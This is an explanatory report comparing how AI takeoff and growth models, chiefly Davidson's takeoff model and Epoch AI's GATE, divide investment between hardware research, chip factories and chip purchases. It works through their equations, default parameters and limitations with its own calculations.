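# How AI growth models divide investment between hardware research, chip factories and chip purchases

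## Three ways to spend money on computing power

In economic models of artificial intelligence (AI) growth, spending on AI makes AI systems more capable, the systems take over work that people do now, the economy produces more, and part of the extra output pays for more AI. Companies need computing power both to train a system (the long calculation in which it learns from data) and to run it afterwards. Modelers have to decide how much money goes into computing power each year and what that money buys. It can pay for hardware research (designing better chips, and better processes and equipment for making them), build fabs (the factories that make semiconductor chips), or buy chips now from existing fabs.

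### From a laboratory to a data center

The H100, an Nvidia processor that many companies have used to train AI systems, shows how these kinds of spending are connected. Years before anyone could buy one, the Dutch company ASML was paying engineers to improve the machines that print circuits onto silicon. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for other firms, was paying to develop a production process that used such machines, and Nvidia was paying for a chip design to suit that process. This research does not itself produce any chips to compute with. In 2022 ASML spent about $3.4 billion on research, TSMC about $5.5 billion and Nvidia about $5.3 billion, according to figures that Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, collected for its GATE model.

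TSMC also needs a fab. In a study of 635 fab projects between 1990 and 2020 (VerWey 2021, cited by Epoch AI), the average time from construction to production was 1.6 to 2.2 years, depending on the region. A cloud company can order H100s, install them in a data center and start computing only after the fab is producing chips.

Tom Davidson of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy estimated the size of each kind of spending in his *Takeoff speeds report* (2023). He put the chip industry's annual revenue at about $550 billion, its research at about $70 billion and its capital spending at about $130 billion. These amounts overlap because buyers pay for much of the research and construction through the price of the chips. They also cover every kind of chip, including those in phones and cars. Davidson guessed that AI chips made up only about $20 billion of the revenue, and he said he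 had not looked closely at any of these numbers. The figures were soon out of date. By 2024 the major AI firms were spending about $50 billion a quarter, according to a rough estimate by Epoch AI.

### What a dollar of chips delivers

Hardware price-performance, which modelers write as H, is the computation that one dollar of chips delivers in a year. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP) per year per dollar, where one FLOP is a single elementary calculation such as a multiplication. GATE's starting value for H comes from the H100, a chip that performs about 10^15 FLOP per second and costs about $40,000. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so one H100 running without pause delivers about 3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. Dividing by the price gives roughly 10^18 FLOP per year per dollar. Epoch AI's paper on the model, *GATE* (2025), prices the same chip at about $30,000, which gives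 the same rounded result.

This number is optimistic because no real chip runs at full speed all year, and the price leaves out cooling, power supply and the cables that let thousands of chips work together. *GATE* lists all three as extra costs at large scale.

The compute stock, Q, is the computing capacity that exists at a given time, in FLOP per year. Each dollar spent on chips adds the current value of H to the stock. At 10^18 FLOP per year per dollar, a billion dollars adds 10^27 FLOP per year (own calculation). Epoch AI assumes that wear removes 30 percent of the stock each year, a rate it takes from failure records for the 18,688 processors in Titan, an American supercomputer. At that rate, half of any batch of chips is gone in a little over two years (own calculation).

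Raw capacity is not quite what matters for AI, because algorithms improve too. If a new training method reaches the same result with half the operations, every chip has in effect become twice as good. Modelers capture this with a software efficiency factor, S, and multiply:

effective compute = compute stock × software efficiency

GATE sets S to 1 at the start of 2025, so effective compute is measured in 2025-equivalent operations. Studies cited in the GATE paper find that the computation needed to reach a fixed benchmark score halves every 9 to 16 months. It is less clear how relevant such benchmarks are to AI that could do most human work, and both Davidson and Epoch AI lean towards slower software progress than the fastest estimates.

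Davidson's summary of his model, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023, applies the same idea to the largest single training run. The run's effective compute equals software efficiency times FLOP per dollar times dollars spent. Because the factors multiply, their growth rates add, and a 10 percent gain in any one of them raises effective compute by 10 percent. The gains differ in how much they cost and how soon they arrive.

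### The research equation

To say what a research dollar achieves, modelers need a rule that links spending to H. The rule in GATE, before any adjustment for physical limits, is:

growth rate of H = θ × H^(−φ) × (research spending)^λ

It descends from the economist Charles Jones's work of 1995 on growth in whole economies. Three constants do the work.

The exponent λ (lambda) expresses the returns to research spending. If λ were 1, doubling the money would make H grow twice as fast. If λ is below 1, doubling the money less than doubles the growth, because research teams duplicate one another's work and some problems take time whatever the budget. The fishing-out exponent φ (phi) expresses how much harder further gains become as chips improve, as when anglers have already taken the easy fish from a pond. A negative φ would mean that past discoveries make new ones easier. The modeler adjusts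 the scaling constant θ (theta) until the equation reproduces the growth seen today.

In GATE's default settings, H starts at 10^18, the world spends $100 billion a year on hardware research, and H grows by 27.5 percent a year, which doubles it about every two and a half years. Epoch AI sets λ at 0.14 and the ratio λ/φ at 5.2, so φ is about 0.027. Doubling the research budget to $200 billion multiplies growth by 2^0.14, or about 1.10, raising it from 27.5 to 30.3 percent a year. H then doubles almost three months sooner. If the budget stays at $100 billion and H itself doubles, fishing out lowers growth only slightly, to 27.0 percent (own calculations).

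Extra money therefore buys little speed on these settings because λ is low. The evidence for that low value is thin. For research on chip manufacturing, Epoch AI started from a value of about 0.4, estimated from the returns to programmers' work on Stockfish, a chess program. It then multiplied this by 0.35 to allow for price effects, presumably because a sudden rush of money into research partly drives up what researchers cost. Epoch AI says that it anchors only "weakly" to the chess estimate.

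The ratio of 5.2 is based on better data, though it measures something else. Davidson calculated it from data on graphics processors between 2006 and 2022, when FLOP per dollar grew about 28 percent a year and cumulative spending on hardware research grew about 5.4 percent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 5.2. His rule of thumb is that each doubling of cumulative research spending brings about 5.2 doublings of FLOP per dollar. The research equation yields the same kind of rule if λ is 1, because H^φ then rises in proportion to cumulative spending, so doubling that spending multiplies H by 2^(1/φ). If λ is below 1, a similar rule holds in the long run when spending grows at a steady rate, because the growth rate of H approaches λ/φ times that rate.

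H's growth rate can approach its long-run value very slowly. If research spending grows by 10 percent a year from GATE's starting point, the ratio implies that H should eventually grow by 52 percent a year. After ten years, with research spending at about $270 billion, the equation gives only 29 percent (own calculation, ignoring physical limits). Modelers who agree on the ratio but not on λ can therefore disagree widely about the next decade.

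A higher φ means that progress stays easier in the textbook convention, which Davidson mentions, but that it gets harder in GATE, whose convention applies from here on. In the textbook convention, Davidson's 5.2 equals 1/(1 − φ), so φ would be about 0.81 (own calculation).

Both models also weaken the returns to research as chips approach the limits of physics. GATE uses a factor that falls from 1 to zero as H rises from 10^18 to a ceiling of 10^23. Once H has risen tenfold, this factor has cut growth by a fifth, while fishing out has cut it by 6 percent (own calculation). On the default settings, most of the slowdown therefore comes from the assumed ceiling, which Epoch AI allows to be a hundred times higher or lower.

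GATE measures research in dollars. Davidson's model instead uses a production function that combines labor, equipment and AI running on chips into a quantity of research, according to the online *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, so AI can speed up the design of better hardware. The GATE paper gives two reasons for its simpler choice. A user who thinks human researchers are the bottleneck can lower λ, and money becomes a better measure of research input as AI automates more research.

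### Better chips, more chips and better software

A gain in H lowers the price of every chip bought afterwards. At 27.5 percent growth, the $40 million that buys 1,000 H100s today will buy the equivalent of 2,000 in two and a half years. But chips bought today can be used during those two and a half years to train a system or serve customers, and the revenue can pay for more chips. At GATE's rate of wear, about half of the original 1,000 will have worn out by then.

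*GATE* stresses that better hardware improves only new purchases, while better software improves the whole installed stock. If hardware efficiency H doubles next year, the owner of 1,000 H100s still has the same chips, minus any that break, until the next order. If software efficiency doubles, those chips can do the work of 2,000. Software research therefore competes for the same money as chips and hardware research, and becomes more attractive as the installed stock grows. Today's budgets do not obviously reflect this. Epoch AI's starting figures are about $5 billion a year for software research, $100 billion for hardware research and $200 billion for computing capacity. The software figure is a rough estimate based on 50,000 researchers at $100,000 each, which looks low for what AI companies pay.

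How much money hardware research deserves depends on how much others will spend on chips afterwards. Davidson argues in a footnote to the *Takeoff speeds report* that somebody who plans to spend $1 trillion on computation for a training run should be willing to spend $500 billion on research that doubles FLOP per dollar. After the doubling, $1 trillion would buy as much computation as $2 trillion would have before. The reasoning is sound if $500 billion does buy a doubling, which depends on λ. On the cumulative rule, H doubles when the total research ever done grows by about 14 percent. With spending of $70 billion a year and 5.4 percent growth, the total so far would be about $1.3 trillion, so the doubling would cost under $200 billion (own calculation, which assumes that money spent quickly is as productive as money spent slowly). With GATE's λ of 0.14, raising the research budget from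 $100 billion to $500 billion a year would shorten the wait for the next doubling only from two and a half years to about two (own calculation). The trillion-dollar buyer would find the research a bargain if the cumulative rule is right, but would probably buy chips if GATE's λ is right.

### Setting the split in advance or solving for it

A modeler can divide the money in one of two ways. The first is to fix a spending path in advance by choosing a share of output, how fast it grows and where it stops. The simulation then follows that path regardless of the returns to research. Davidson's model is the main example. In it, hardware research spending grows by about 17 percent a year, up to a cap, once investors notice what AI is worth.

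The alternative is an optimized allocation, in which the computer searches for the division of spending that best serves a stated goal. GATE does this with a social planner, an imagined single decision-maker who allocates the whole economy's output to maximize people's welfare over time. That output is gross world product (GWP), the total value of what the world produces in a year, which is about $110 trillion at the start of GATE's simulations.

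Epoch AI wrote the code for Davidson's model two years before it released its own, according to its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, so the choice of method does not follow from rival schools of thought about AI. A fixed path can start from companies' real budgets, but its later years are the modeler's guess about how people will behave in a situation nobody has seen. An optimized allocation avoids this guess but assumes that the planner knows the returns to research and can redirect trillions of dollars accordingly. Epoch AI warns that this assumption can make GATE's investment figures for the first simulated years differ considerably from real ones.

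In Davidson's model, a higher λ makes chips improve faster, but the growth rate and cap of the research budget stay as he set them. In GATE, the planner also revises the budget when λ changes.

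## Spending paths set in advance: Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson's model estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to do a fifth of the world's cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. He weights each task by the wages people earn for it, and he calls AI that can do practically all of them artificial general intelligence (AGI). The answer depends on how fast the effective compute of the largest training run grows, so he set the growth of world spending on chips, hardware research and software research himself, using industry records and historical comparisons. According to Open Philanthropy, the model's median prediction for the transition is three years.

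### Wake-up

All the spending paths change pace at wake-up. The *Takeoff speeds report* argues that AI systems short of AGI could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to gross world product (GWP), which it puts at $85 trillion, while the world was investing only tens of billions in AI. Davidson expects powerful governments, the heads of large technology companies and military leaders to notice this gap at wake-up, and then to raise investment as fast as they can until it reaches trillions of dollars a year. He thinks impressive demonstrations will probably convince them, and that they will notice at the latest when AI is producing that much value. He roughly estimates that automating 20 percent of cognitive tasks would add about $20 trillion to GWP, so he thinks wake-up will very likely come before the transition he is timing.

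The simulation treats this change of mind as happening at a single moment. A reviewer at the blog Astral Codex Ten gives Davidson's guess for that moment as about 2034 and calls it far too conservative. The reviewer also considers the single moment a simplification, since investors really change their minds gradually. In either case, spending speeds up because people believe that AI is valuable, regardless of the returns to hardware research or the price of chips.

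### Starting levels, growth rates and ceilings

Davidson mostly gives dollar amounts, which are harder to compare than shares of GWP, so the figures with an asterisk in this table are this report's calculations from his numbers. His growth rates compound continuously, so a rate of 17 percent means an increase of 18.5 percent over a full year, and 22 percent means almost 25 percent.

| Spending on | Level in 2022 | Growth before wake-up | Growth after wake-up | Ceiling | Davidson's reasons |
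|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware research | $80 billion, 0.09% of GWP* | about 5% | 17% | 3% of GWP, about $2.5 trillion | Chip companies in high demand and postwar American research programs mostly grew by 10–30% a year. The ceiling keeps research in proportion to chip sales. |
| Software research | 0.02% of GWP, $17 billion* | 20% | 25% | None in his chapter on investment | The field is small and was already growing by 20% a year or more. |
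| Chip purchases | $550 billion for all chips, 0.65% of GWP*; $20 billion for AI chips, 0.02%* | about 20%* | 22% | 10% of GWP, about $10 trillion | TSMC's growth, wartime munitions output and the time needed to build a fab. The ceiling starts from the share of output that goes to wages. |

The 20 percent for chip purchases before wake-up comes from Davidson's guess that spending on graphics processors, the kind of chip most used for AI, would grow about fivefold by 2030.

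The model's starting levels are rough. Davidson estimates the number of people in hardware research by multiplying the world's population by the share of GWP spent on that research, which gives 16 million. He admits that this is ten to a hundred times too many, because these researchers earn far more than average and use expensive equipment. A headcount of 16 million also implies a share of about 0.2 percent, twice the one in the table (own calculation). He has the headcount growing by 7 percent a year before wake-up, while his chapter on investment has spending growing by 5 percent. He thinks the headcount matters little, because in his simulations the size of training runs nearly always limits automation before the supply of chips to replace workers does.

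Which research to count is also unclear. The $80 billion in the table covers semiconductor research. Research on computing and electronics as a whole comes to about $400 billion, and research aimed at AI chips alone was perhaps a few billion. Davidson suspects that the narrow figure matters more in the next few years, when companies can still adapt existing manufacturing processes to AI, and the broad one later, when they will need new kinds of computing. If so, the $80 billion figure may understate hardware progress early on and overstate it later.

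To arrive at the 17 percent, Davidson looked at past efforts to expand research quickly. American defense research grew by 15 percent a year from 1950 to 1962, and space research grew by 36 percent a year from 1954 to 1966, though from a small base. Between 2016 and 2021, Nvidia raised its research spending by 19 percent a year and ASML by 17 percent, but TSMC by only 4 or 5 percent. Davidson expects demand after wake-up to be stronger than in any of these cases, and he thinks enough capable people could move from physics, materials science and finance to double the field every three or four years. He would be surprised by a rate below 8 percent or above 35 percent.

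Davidson's 22 percent growth rate for chips is an average of three rough ranges. He estimated 15 to 30 percent from TSMC's revenue growth, 20 to 30 percent from munitions production in the Second World War, and 10 to 25 percent from the two to five years it takes to build a fab. He gave the least weight to the growth of the whole semiconductor industry (6 to 18 percent), since demand after wake-up should be much higher. For software research, he chose a rate a little above the growth he could already see. He describes these numbers as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data", and that seems right. For instance, wartime manufacturers could often refit existing plants to make munitions, but chipmakers cannot do this for advanced chips.

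Davidson bases his ceiling for chip spending on wages, which make up about 60 percent of output. If AI came to play the role that human brains play now, the world might spend a comparable share on the chips that run it. He lowers this to 10 percent to allow for the other costs of running AI and for the chance that AI labor will be cheaper than human labor. For the research ceiling, he notes that chip sales are about six times research spending, although his own figures of $550 billion and $70 billion give a ratio of nearly eight. He then assumes chip sales of $30 trillion, which gives research spending of $5 trillion, and halves that because the whole world spends only about $2 trillion on research of every kind. But $30 trillion is about three times his ceiling for chips, so the two ceilings are inconsistent. With sales of $10 trillion, his ratio of six would give research spending of about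 $1.7 trillion, or 2 percent of GWP (own calculation).

Davidson also sets a path for the share of the world's compute that goes into the largest training run, which rises after wake-up until it reaches about 10 percent. In his summary figures, this share grows by 75 percent a year and chip spending grows by 22 percent, so spending on the largest run grows by 97 percent. At first, most of this growth therefore comes from concentrating chips that companies have already bought or would have bought anyway.

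### From research budgets to better chips

A hardware research budget pays for researchers and for equipment such as test facilities. Davidson assumes for simplicity that real spending on both grows at the same rate. He combines them with AI in this formula:

research input = capital^0.3 × labor^(0.7 × (1 − f)) × compute^(0.7 × f)

Here f is the fraction of cognitive research tasks that AI performs, and compute means the effective compute that runs AI on those tasks. The exponent 0.3 comes from data on research in general, where equipment and other capital account for about a third of the cost or less. When f is zero, people do all the cognitive tasks, and doubling their number multiplies research input by 2^0.7, or about 1.6. When AI does half the cognitive tasks, labor and compute each have an exponent of 0.35, so doubling either one multiplies research input by about 1.27 (own calculations).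 When f reaches 1, the formula no longer includes human researchers, but it still includes equipment.

Research input then adds to a cumulative total, and H rises with that total by Davidson's rule of 5.2 doublings for each doubling.

In this model, AI takes over a task once somebody has completed a training run large enough to produce a system that can do it, and there is enough computing capacity to run the copies needed to replace the people doing it. Davidson's best guess is that training AI to do all cognitive tasks takes about 10,000 times as much effective compute as training it to do 20 percent of them. He assumes that AI systems that can do a researcher's whole job would be about 60 times as productive as human researchers, because they could think faster, never sleep and stay motivated.

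Suppose that AI does a quarter of the cognitive tasks in hardware research and that the effective compute it uses doubles roughly every eight months, a continuous growth rate of 100 percent a year. AI then adds 17.5 percentage points a year to the growth of research input, slightly more than the 17 percent by which Davidson expects human budgets to grow. With the human and equipment shares included, research input grows by about 31 percent a year (own calculation). Yet the research budget grows by only 17 percent, because Davidson deliberately includes people and equipment but not the value of the AI systems. The chips that run AI researchers come out of the world's compute stock, so money counted as chip purchases in the model pays for part of the hardware research.

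The formula above is a simplified version. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the full model uses three production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. They have a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) form, in which a single number sets how easily one input can replace another. Astral Codex Ten reports that Davidson set this number to −0.5, which makes tasks poor substitutes for one another. If AI does nine tasks out of ten extremely fast, the tenth still limits the pace of research. Davidson also gives ordinary computing a share of research tasks that stays fixed as AI improves.

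Better designs do not help anyone until a fab has made the chips. The *Takeoff speeds report* handles this by adding each year's purchases to the existing stock:

compute stock next year = compute stock this year + GWP × share spent on chips × H

Improving H therefore affects only the last term. The equation has no term for chips wearing out, so old chips are more useful than they are in GATE. Users can also add a lag between the design of a better chip and the start of its production.

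The slowest step comes earlier, in the cumulative research total. If annual research spending starts to grow by 17 percent instead of 5, the growth of that total barely changes at first. Davidson estimates that H takes more than ten years to reach its new growth rate, which he calculates as 5.2 × 17, or 88 percent a year.

### What the model optimizes

Some choices inside the model do follow from what is profitable. People leave a task when enough AI is running on it that their time is worth more elsewhere, and those who remain in research divide their time evenly among the tasks that AI cannot yet do. An even split is best in the simplified version if those tasks are equally important, because the inputs to all tasks multiply and neglecting one lowers the total. Less demanding tasks go to smaller AI systems that can do them, which saves compute.

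Davidson sets the rest in advance. This includes the shares of GWP spent on chips and on both kinds of research, the maximum share of compute for the largest training run, and the share of compute for AI systems working on software research. That last share climbs quickly to about 10 percent after wake-up. The simulation doesn't calculate whether a billion dollars would be better spent on research or on data centers. Nobody in the model compares the return on an investment with its cost, and nobody refuses to fund a company because its earlier projects lost money.

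The dollar amounts still depend partly on economic growth, because Davidson adds any increase in GWP growth to the growth rate of chip spending. If automation raises GWP growth from 3 percent to 5, chip spending grows by 24 percent instead of 22. He considers this conservative, because if compute were scarce, people would probably direct AI towards making more chips first.

### One run, year by year

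The table below is this report's own calculation of spending under Davidson's growth rates. It starts with $80 billion of hardware research and $20 billion of AI chips in 2022, and places wake-up in 2034. The calculation assumes the world had spent about $1.5 trillion on hardware research by 2022, so the cumulative total was growing by 5.4 percent a year. It leaves out AI's contribution to research, physical limits and duplicated research effort.

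| Year | Hardware research ($ billion) | AI chip purchases ($ billion) | Growth rate of H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 80 | 20 | 28% |
| 2028 | 108 | 66 | 27% |
| 2034 (wake-up) | 146 | 220 | 27% |
| 2035 | 173 | 275 | 30% |
| 2036 | 205 | 342 | 34% |
| 2037 | 243 | 427 | 37% |
| 2038 | 288 | 532 | 41% |
| 2039 | 341 | 662 | 45% |
| 2040 | 404 | 825 | 49% |
| 2043 | 673 | 1,600 | 59% |

Spending changes little in the year after wake-up, which is odd, because governments and investors are supposed to have realized by then that trillions of dollars are at stake. Research spending rises by $27 billion, and the growth rate of chip purchases rises only from 20 to 22 percent a year. Davidson suspects that the model is too conservative about hardware research. In the model, spending on it only grows faster after wake-up, but it might also make a one-time jump, which would shorten the long wait for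 H to speed up.

At these rates, hardware research would reach its ceiling of 3 percent of GWP around 2057, and chip purchases would reach theirs of 10 percent around 2055 (own calculation, with GWP growing by 3 percent a year). Davidson notes that AGI typically arrives in the model before chip spending reaches its ceiling. The mismatch between the two ceilings therefore makes little difference, but the growth rates matter a great deal.

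The full simulation also includes work done by AI itself. Astral Codex Ten describes a median run in which the effective compute of the largest training run starts at about 10^24 FLOP in 2022 and grows roughly tenfold a year for a while, mostly because companies pay for larger runs. Around 2040 AI becomes able to do much of the research on AI and chips, and AGI follows in about 2043. Progress in those last few years, mainly in software, exceeds that of whole decades before. The table's last two rows therefore understate how fast H would be growing by then. They probably understate chip spending too, since GWP would be accelerating.

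### Why fix the paths?

Davidson's main argument is that after wake-up, people will be willing to pay far more for compute than anyone can deliver, so the limit is how quickly the world can produce chips and train researchers. Nobody could have bought $100 billion of AI chips in 2022, because Nvidia's data-center business, which accounted for a large part of the market, was selling about $10 billion a year. Someone trying to spend $100 billion on software researchers would also have run short of good people. Davidson grants that higher offers would draw in some more workers and chips, but expects this effect to shrink past a certain point.

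For the same reason, he counts real quantities. If salaries double and the number of researchers stays the same, he records no increase in research. For chips, he assumes a constant price per chip, so growth in spending always means more chips and growth in H always means better ones. He calls this part of his framework conceptually confused and suggests it might be better to count chips instead of dollars.

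If he is right about supply, even a planner who knew the exact returns would have little choice in how to divide money between research and chips. Money is plentiful, but the number of specialists limits research and the number of fabs limits chip production. Research and chip production both grow as fast as those limits allow.

This argument works better for the years just after wake-up than for the rest of the simulation. Before wake-up, spending isn't pushing against the limits of supply, and the 5 percent growth in research continues a trend. Much later, when chips and research together take more than a tenth of GWP, money is no longer plentiful. The limits are also less separate than the argument assumes, since some of the same engineers can either design the next manufacturing process or help expand production with the current one. Davidson concedes that chip research and chip manufacturing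 often merge in practice, for instance when a company has to build a new fab to make a new type of chip.

When H is near its physical maximum, another dollar of research achieves almost nothing. The research budget still grows by 17 percent a year towards $2.5 trillion, even though the money could buy chips instead. In *GATE*, the planner could move that money elsewhere.

Spending on AI chips since Davidson wrote has also grown faster than his numbers imply. Growth of 22 percent a year from $20 billion in 2022 gives about $31 billion of AI chips in 2024 (own calculation), while Epoch AI's rough estimate for the major AI firms is $50 billion a quarter. That estimate may include more than chips, and some of the growth came from higher prices and from fabs that switched to AI from other chips. Davidson also meant his 22 percent as a limit on chip production as a whole. But compute in his simulation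 grows at the rate he chose, so a surge in spending on this scale, whatever its causes, can appear only if someone enters a new rate.

Davidson accepts much of this criticism. He calls the missing profit incentives a significant weakness of his report and says that Epoch AI was working on a model in which companies invest for future profit. He also says that takeoff could be slower than he predicts if AI companies fail to capture the value they create, since they may then never raise the money for training runs above about $5 billion, even after many important people have woken up to AI's potential. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reviewed the GATE paper for Epoch AI and thought it showed better than earlier models, including Davidson's, how AI earns money that then pays for more fabs. He says in *Comments from Ryan* that he spent about three hours on the review.

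Fixed paths have a practical advantage because the computer only has to step forward from one year to the next. Readers who disagree with the 17 percent can try another figure in the online playground that Epoch AI built for the model. A model that optimizes spending has to search for the best path first, and the search can fail. In its documentation for GATE, Epoch AI warns that some parameter settings make the results unreliable for this reason, and advises users to adjust the settings slightly and check whether the results change much. Davidson's model has no such search, so a strange result comes from his assumptions.

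### Other models that take compute or spending as given

Davidson started from a report on "biological anchors" by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, who estimated how much computation AGI might need by comparing it with brains and other biological systems. In her best-guess forecast, spending on the largest training run doubles every two and a half years until it reaches 1 percent of American output, and then grows by 3 percent a year. H also doubles every two and a half years until it reaches a maximum, regardless of research spending. Davidson made hardware progress depend on research spending but set that spending in advance.

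Several later forecasts have more of their inputs set in advance than Davidson's model does. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027* and a separate forecast of computing power. In that forecast, the world's stock of AI-relevant compute grows by a factor of about 2.25 a year and reaches ten times its starting size by the end of 2027. The forecasters based this rate on chip production and chip efficiency, but the scenario has no hardware research budget that could raise it. The forecasts the group published in 2026 build on a model it released at the end of 2025, in which the forecasters again supply the future growth of compute and of the human research workforce. AI speeds up software research in this model, but companies do not buy more chips if that research turns out to be unusually productive.

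This kind of model also needs a rule for dividing compute among training, experiments and running AI researchers. Progress is fastest when an extra chip would add the same amount of progress in each use. A division that forecasters fix themselves may not meet this condition. For example, a simulated company may leave thousands of chips running AI researchers who have too few chips for their experiments. Davidson's 10 percent shares for the largest training run and for software research have the same problem.

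Forecasters who update Davidson's model have usually kept its structure and changed the inputs. One update raised the yearly growth in the effective compute of training runs from about 2.5-fold to about twelvefold, in line with Epoch AI's measurements. This change, together with a higher estimate of how much research AI can already automate, moved the mean date for full automation to about 2030, more than a decade earlier than in Davidson's median run.

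## Spending chosen by a planner: GATE

In Epoch AI's GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model), spending on chips and research is endogenous, which means that the model calculates it from its own equations instead of following preset paths. GATE builds on a standard growth model, in which a social planner decides each year how much of the world's output people consume and how much they invest. The planner in the standard model can invest only in ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines, but GATE adds compute, hardware research and software research as options.

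### What the planner decides each year

At the start of a simulated year, the planner has whatever earlier years left behind: workers, ordinary capital, a compute stock, the current values of H and software efficiency, and the largest AI system that anyone has trained. These determine how much the world can produce that year. The planner then divides the output:

world output = consumption + ordinary capital + compute + hardware research + software research

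The planner cannot borrow, so a dollar for a data center has to come out of consumption or one of the other investments. Any of these amounts can be zero, but none can be negative.

The planner also divides the year's effective compute between training AI and running it. Training compute adds to the size of the largest system. The rest runs AI on tasks that people would otherwise do. By the start of the next year, research has raised H and software efficiency, new chips have joined the compute stock while old ones have worn out, and ordinary capital has lost 6.5 percent of its value.

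The planner's goal is to make this sum as large as possible:

welfare = sum over all years of: discount factor × (c^(1 − η) − 1) / (1 − η)

Here c is average consumption per person. The discount factor, which makes later years count for less, shrinks by about 4.75 percent a year. This is a 5 percent discount rate minus 0.25 percent population growth, because more people will be alive in later years. The exponent η (eta), which economists call risk aversion, sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. At the default of 1.45, an extra dollar is worth a little over a third as much to people whose consumption has doubled (own calculation).

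These two settings determine the return an investment must earn before the planner will make it. In growth models of this type, the required return is the discount rate plus η times the growth rate of consumption per person. It is about 9.4 percent a year if consumption grows by 3 percent, and 34 percent if it grows by 20 percent (own calculations). The planner has less reason to ask people to save now if AI is about to make everyone rich.

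### How compute becomes output

To decide what a chip is worth, the planner needs a rule for what AI can do with it. In GATE, the share of tasks that AI can do depends on the effective compute used to train the largest system. By default, AI can do 10 percent of tasks at the start, and a system that can do all of them needs 10^36.5 FLOP of training, about 60 billion times the largest training run at the start of 2025. The share begins to rise once training reaches about 10^30.6 FLOP, and each further tenfold increase adds about 15 percentage points (own calculations).

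The planner can reach new tasks sooner by letting a smaller system compute for longer on each one. At most, this has the same effect as a training run about 300 times larger. But a system with a tenth of the training that a task requires needs 100 times as much compute to do it. A larger training run therefore uses more compute now but saves compute every time AI does a hard task later.

Epoch AI counts the AI that performs tasks as "digital workers". Replacing one person takes about 10^15 effective FLOP a year on the easiest tasks and 10^24 on the hardest. With 2025 software, each digital worker on the hardest tasks would need about 33 H100s, or $1.3 million of chips (own calculation). If H doubles, the chips for each additional digital worker cost half as much, which is how the planner benefits from hardware research.

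Digital and human workers then combine with ordinary capital to produce output. Tasks are poor substitutes for one another, as in Davidson's model, but people whose tasks AI takes over can move to tasks it cannot yet do. If AI did 30 percent of tasks in unlimited amounts and people divided their time among the other 70 percent, output would be about 80 percent higher than if people did everything, even with no extra capital (own calculation from the default settings). Partial automation is therefore very valuable to the planner.

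### The default values

This table lists the settings that most affect how spending is divided, with the range users can choose from for each in the online version of the model.

| Setting | Default | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Gross world product (GWP) | $110 trillion | $105–115 trillion |
| Hardware research at the start | $100 billion a year | $10 billion–$1 trillion |
| Compute investment at the start | $200 billion a year | $50–800 billion |
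| Software research at the start | $5 billion a year | $1–25 billion |
| Returns to hardware research spending (λ) | 0.14 | 0.0625–1 |
| Fishing-out exponent for hardware (φ) | 0.0769 | 0.01–1 |
| Returns to software research spending | 0.14 | 0.0625–1 |
| Fishing-out exponent for software | 0.32 | 0.1–1 |
| Discount rate | 5% | 3–7% |
| Risk aversion (η) | 1.45 | 1–6 |

The three starting budgets describe the world before the planner takes over and do not limit its later choices. Epoch AI uses the two research budgets to set the scaling constants in the research equations. The published defaults contain some mistakes. One heading gives $10 billion for software research, but the arithmetic under it gives $5 billion. The entry for the returns to software research swaps the default and the lower limit.

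Epoch AI calculates φ by dividing 0.4, its estimate before the allowance for price effects, by Davidson's ratio of 5.2. The result is almost three times the 0.027 obtained by dividing 0.14 by the same ratio. For research measured in money, λ/φ is then only about 1.8, and calculations that use 0.027 understate how hard it is to improve chips. With the published value, a doubling of H lowers its growth rate from 27.5 to 26.1 percent a year. Once H has risen tenfold, fishing out has cut growth by 16 percent, nearly as much as the 20 percent cut from the approaching physical ceiling. Even if research spending grows by 10 percent a year, H grows by only about 26 percent a year after a decade, leaving the ceiling aside (own calculations).

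At first, software research looks much cheaper than hardware research. Doubling its budget costs $5 billion and raises the growth of software efficiency by a tenth, from 70 to 77 percent a year. Doubling the hardware research budget also speeds up the growth of H by a tenth, but costs $100 billion. However, software gains run out sooner. After a tenfold improvement in software efficiency, the same $5 billion a year would give growth of only about 25 percent (own calculations).

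The value of η also affects how much the planner invests. Epoch AI started from a survey of 2,735 published estimates, in which the average for the United States implies an η of about 1.7. It chose a lower value because households in richer countries seem more willing to postpone consumption, and people in GATE become very rich. With an η of 1.7, the required return at 20 percent growth would be 39 percent instead of 34 percent (own calculation).

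### How the computer finds the best plan

Nobody can solve these equations by hand, so the computer uses gradient descent to search for a good plan. It starts with a guess for every year's spending shares, simulates the world economy under that guess and adds up welfare. It then works out which small changes to the shares would raise welfare, makes them and simulates again. The search ends when further changes hardly help or when the computer reaches its limit on attempts.

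In each one-year step, the planner chooses five shares of output and two shares of compute. Each set has to add up to 100 percent, which leaves five free choices a year. The computer solves for 160 years at once, so it adjusts 800 numbers together (own calculation), but it reports only the first 80 years. Without the extra years, the planner would have no reason to invest near the end of the reported period, because the returns would come after the simulation ended. Epoch AI tried longer horizons and found the results barely changed.

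A search like this can stop at a plan that is better than all similar plans but still far from the best one. Epoch AI tests for this by solving the problem again with much cruder plans, such as one set of shares for all the years before automation and another for the years of partial automation. If a crude plan gives higher welfare than the detailed one, the search has failed. The other test changes how the model values very high consumption, where extra consumption adds so little welfare that the computer can hardly tell which changes improve the plan.

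These tests can catch some failures but can't prove that a plan is the best. Epoch AI's published description of the method still includes a drafting note to explain how the search avoids getting stuck. When Greenblatt tried the online version, one of his simulations never finished.

### Twenty-five trillion dollars in the first year

With the default settings, the planner invests about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24 percent of GWP (Potlogea and Ho 2025, *AI and explosive growth redux*). The three starting budgets in the table add up to $305 billion, so the planner raises spending about 80-fold in one year (own calculation). Three months earlier, in *GATE*, Epoch AI had put this investment at 20 percent of output, or nearly $20 trillion, and called it unrealistic.

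The world saves about 27 percent of its output, according to the World Bank figure that Epoch AI uses. The planner's AI budget would take almost all of those savings, and much of the money comes out of investment in ordinary capital. In the simulation, the world builds fabs and data centers instead of houses and roads, years before AI produces much.

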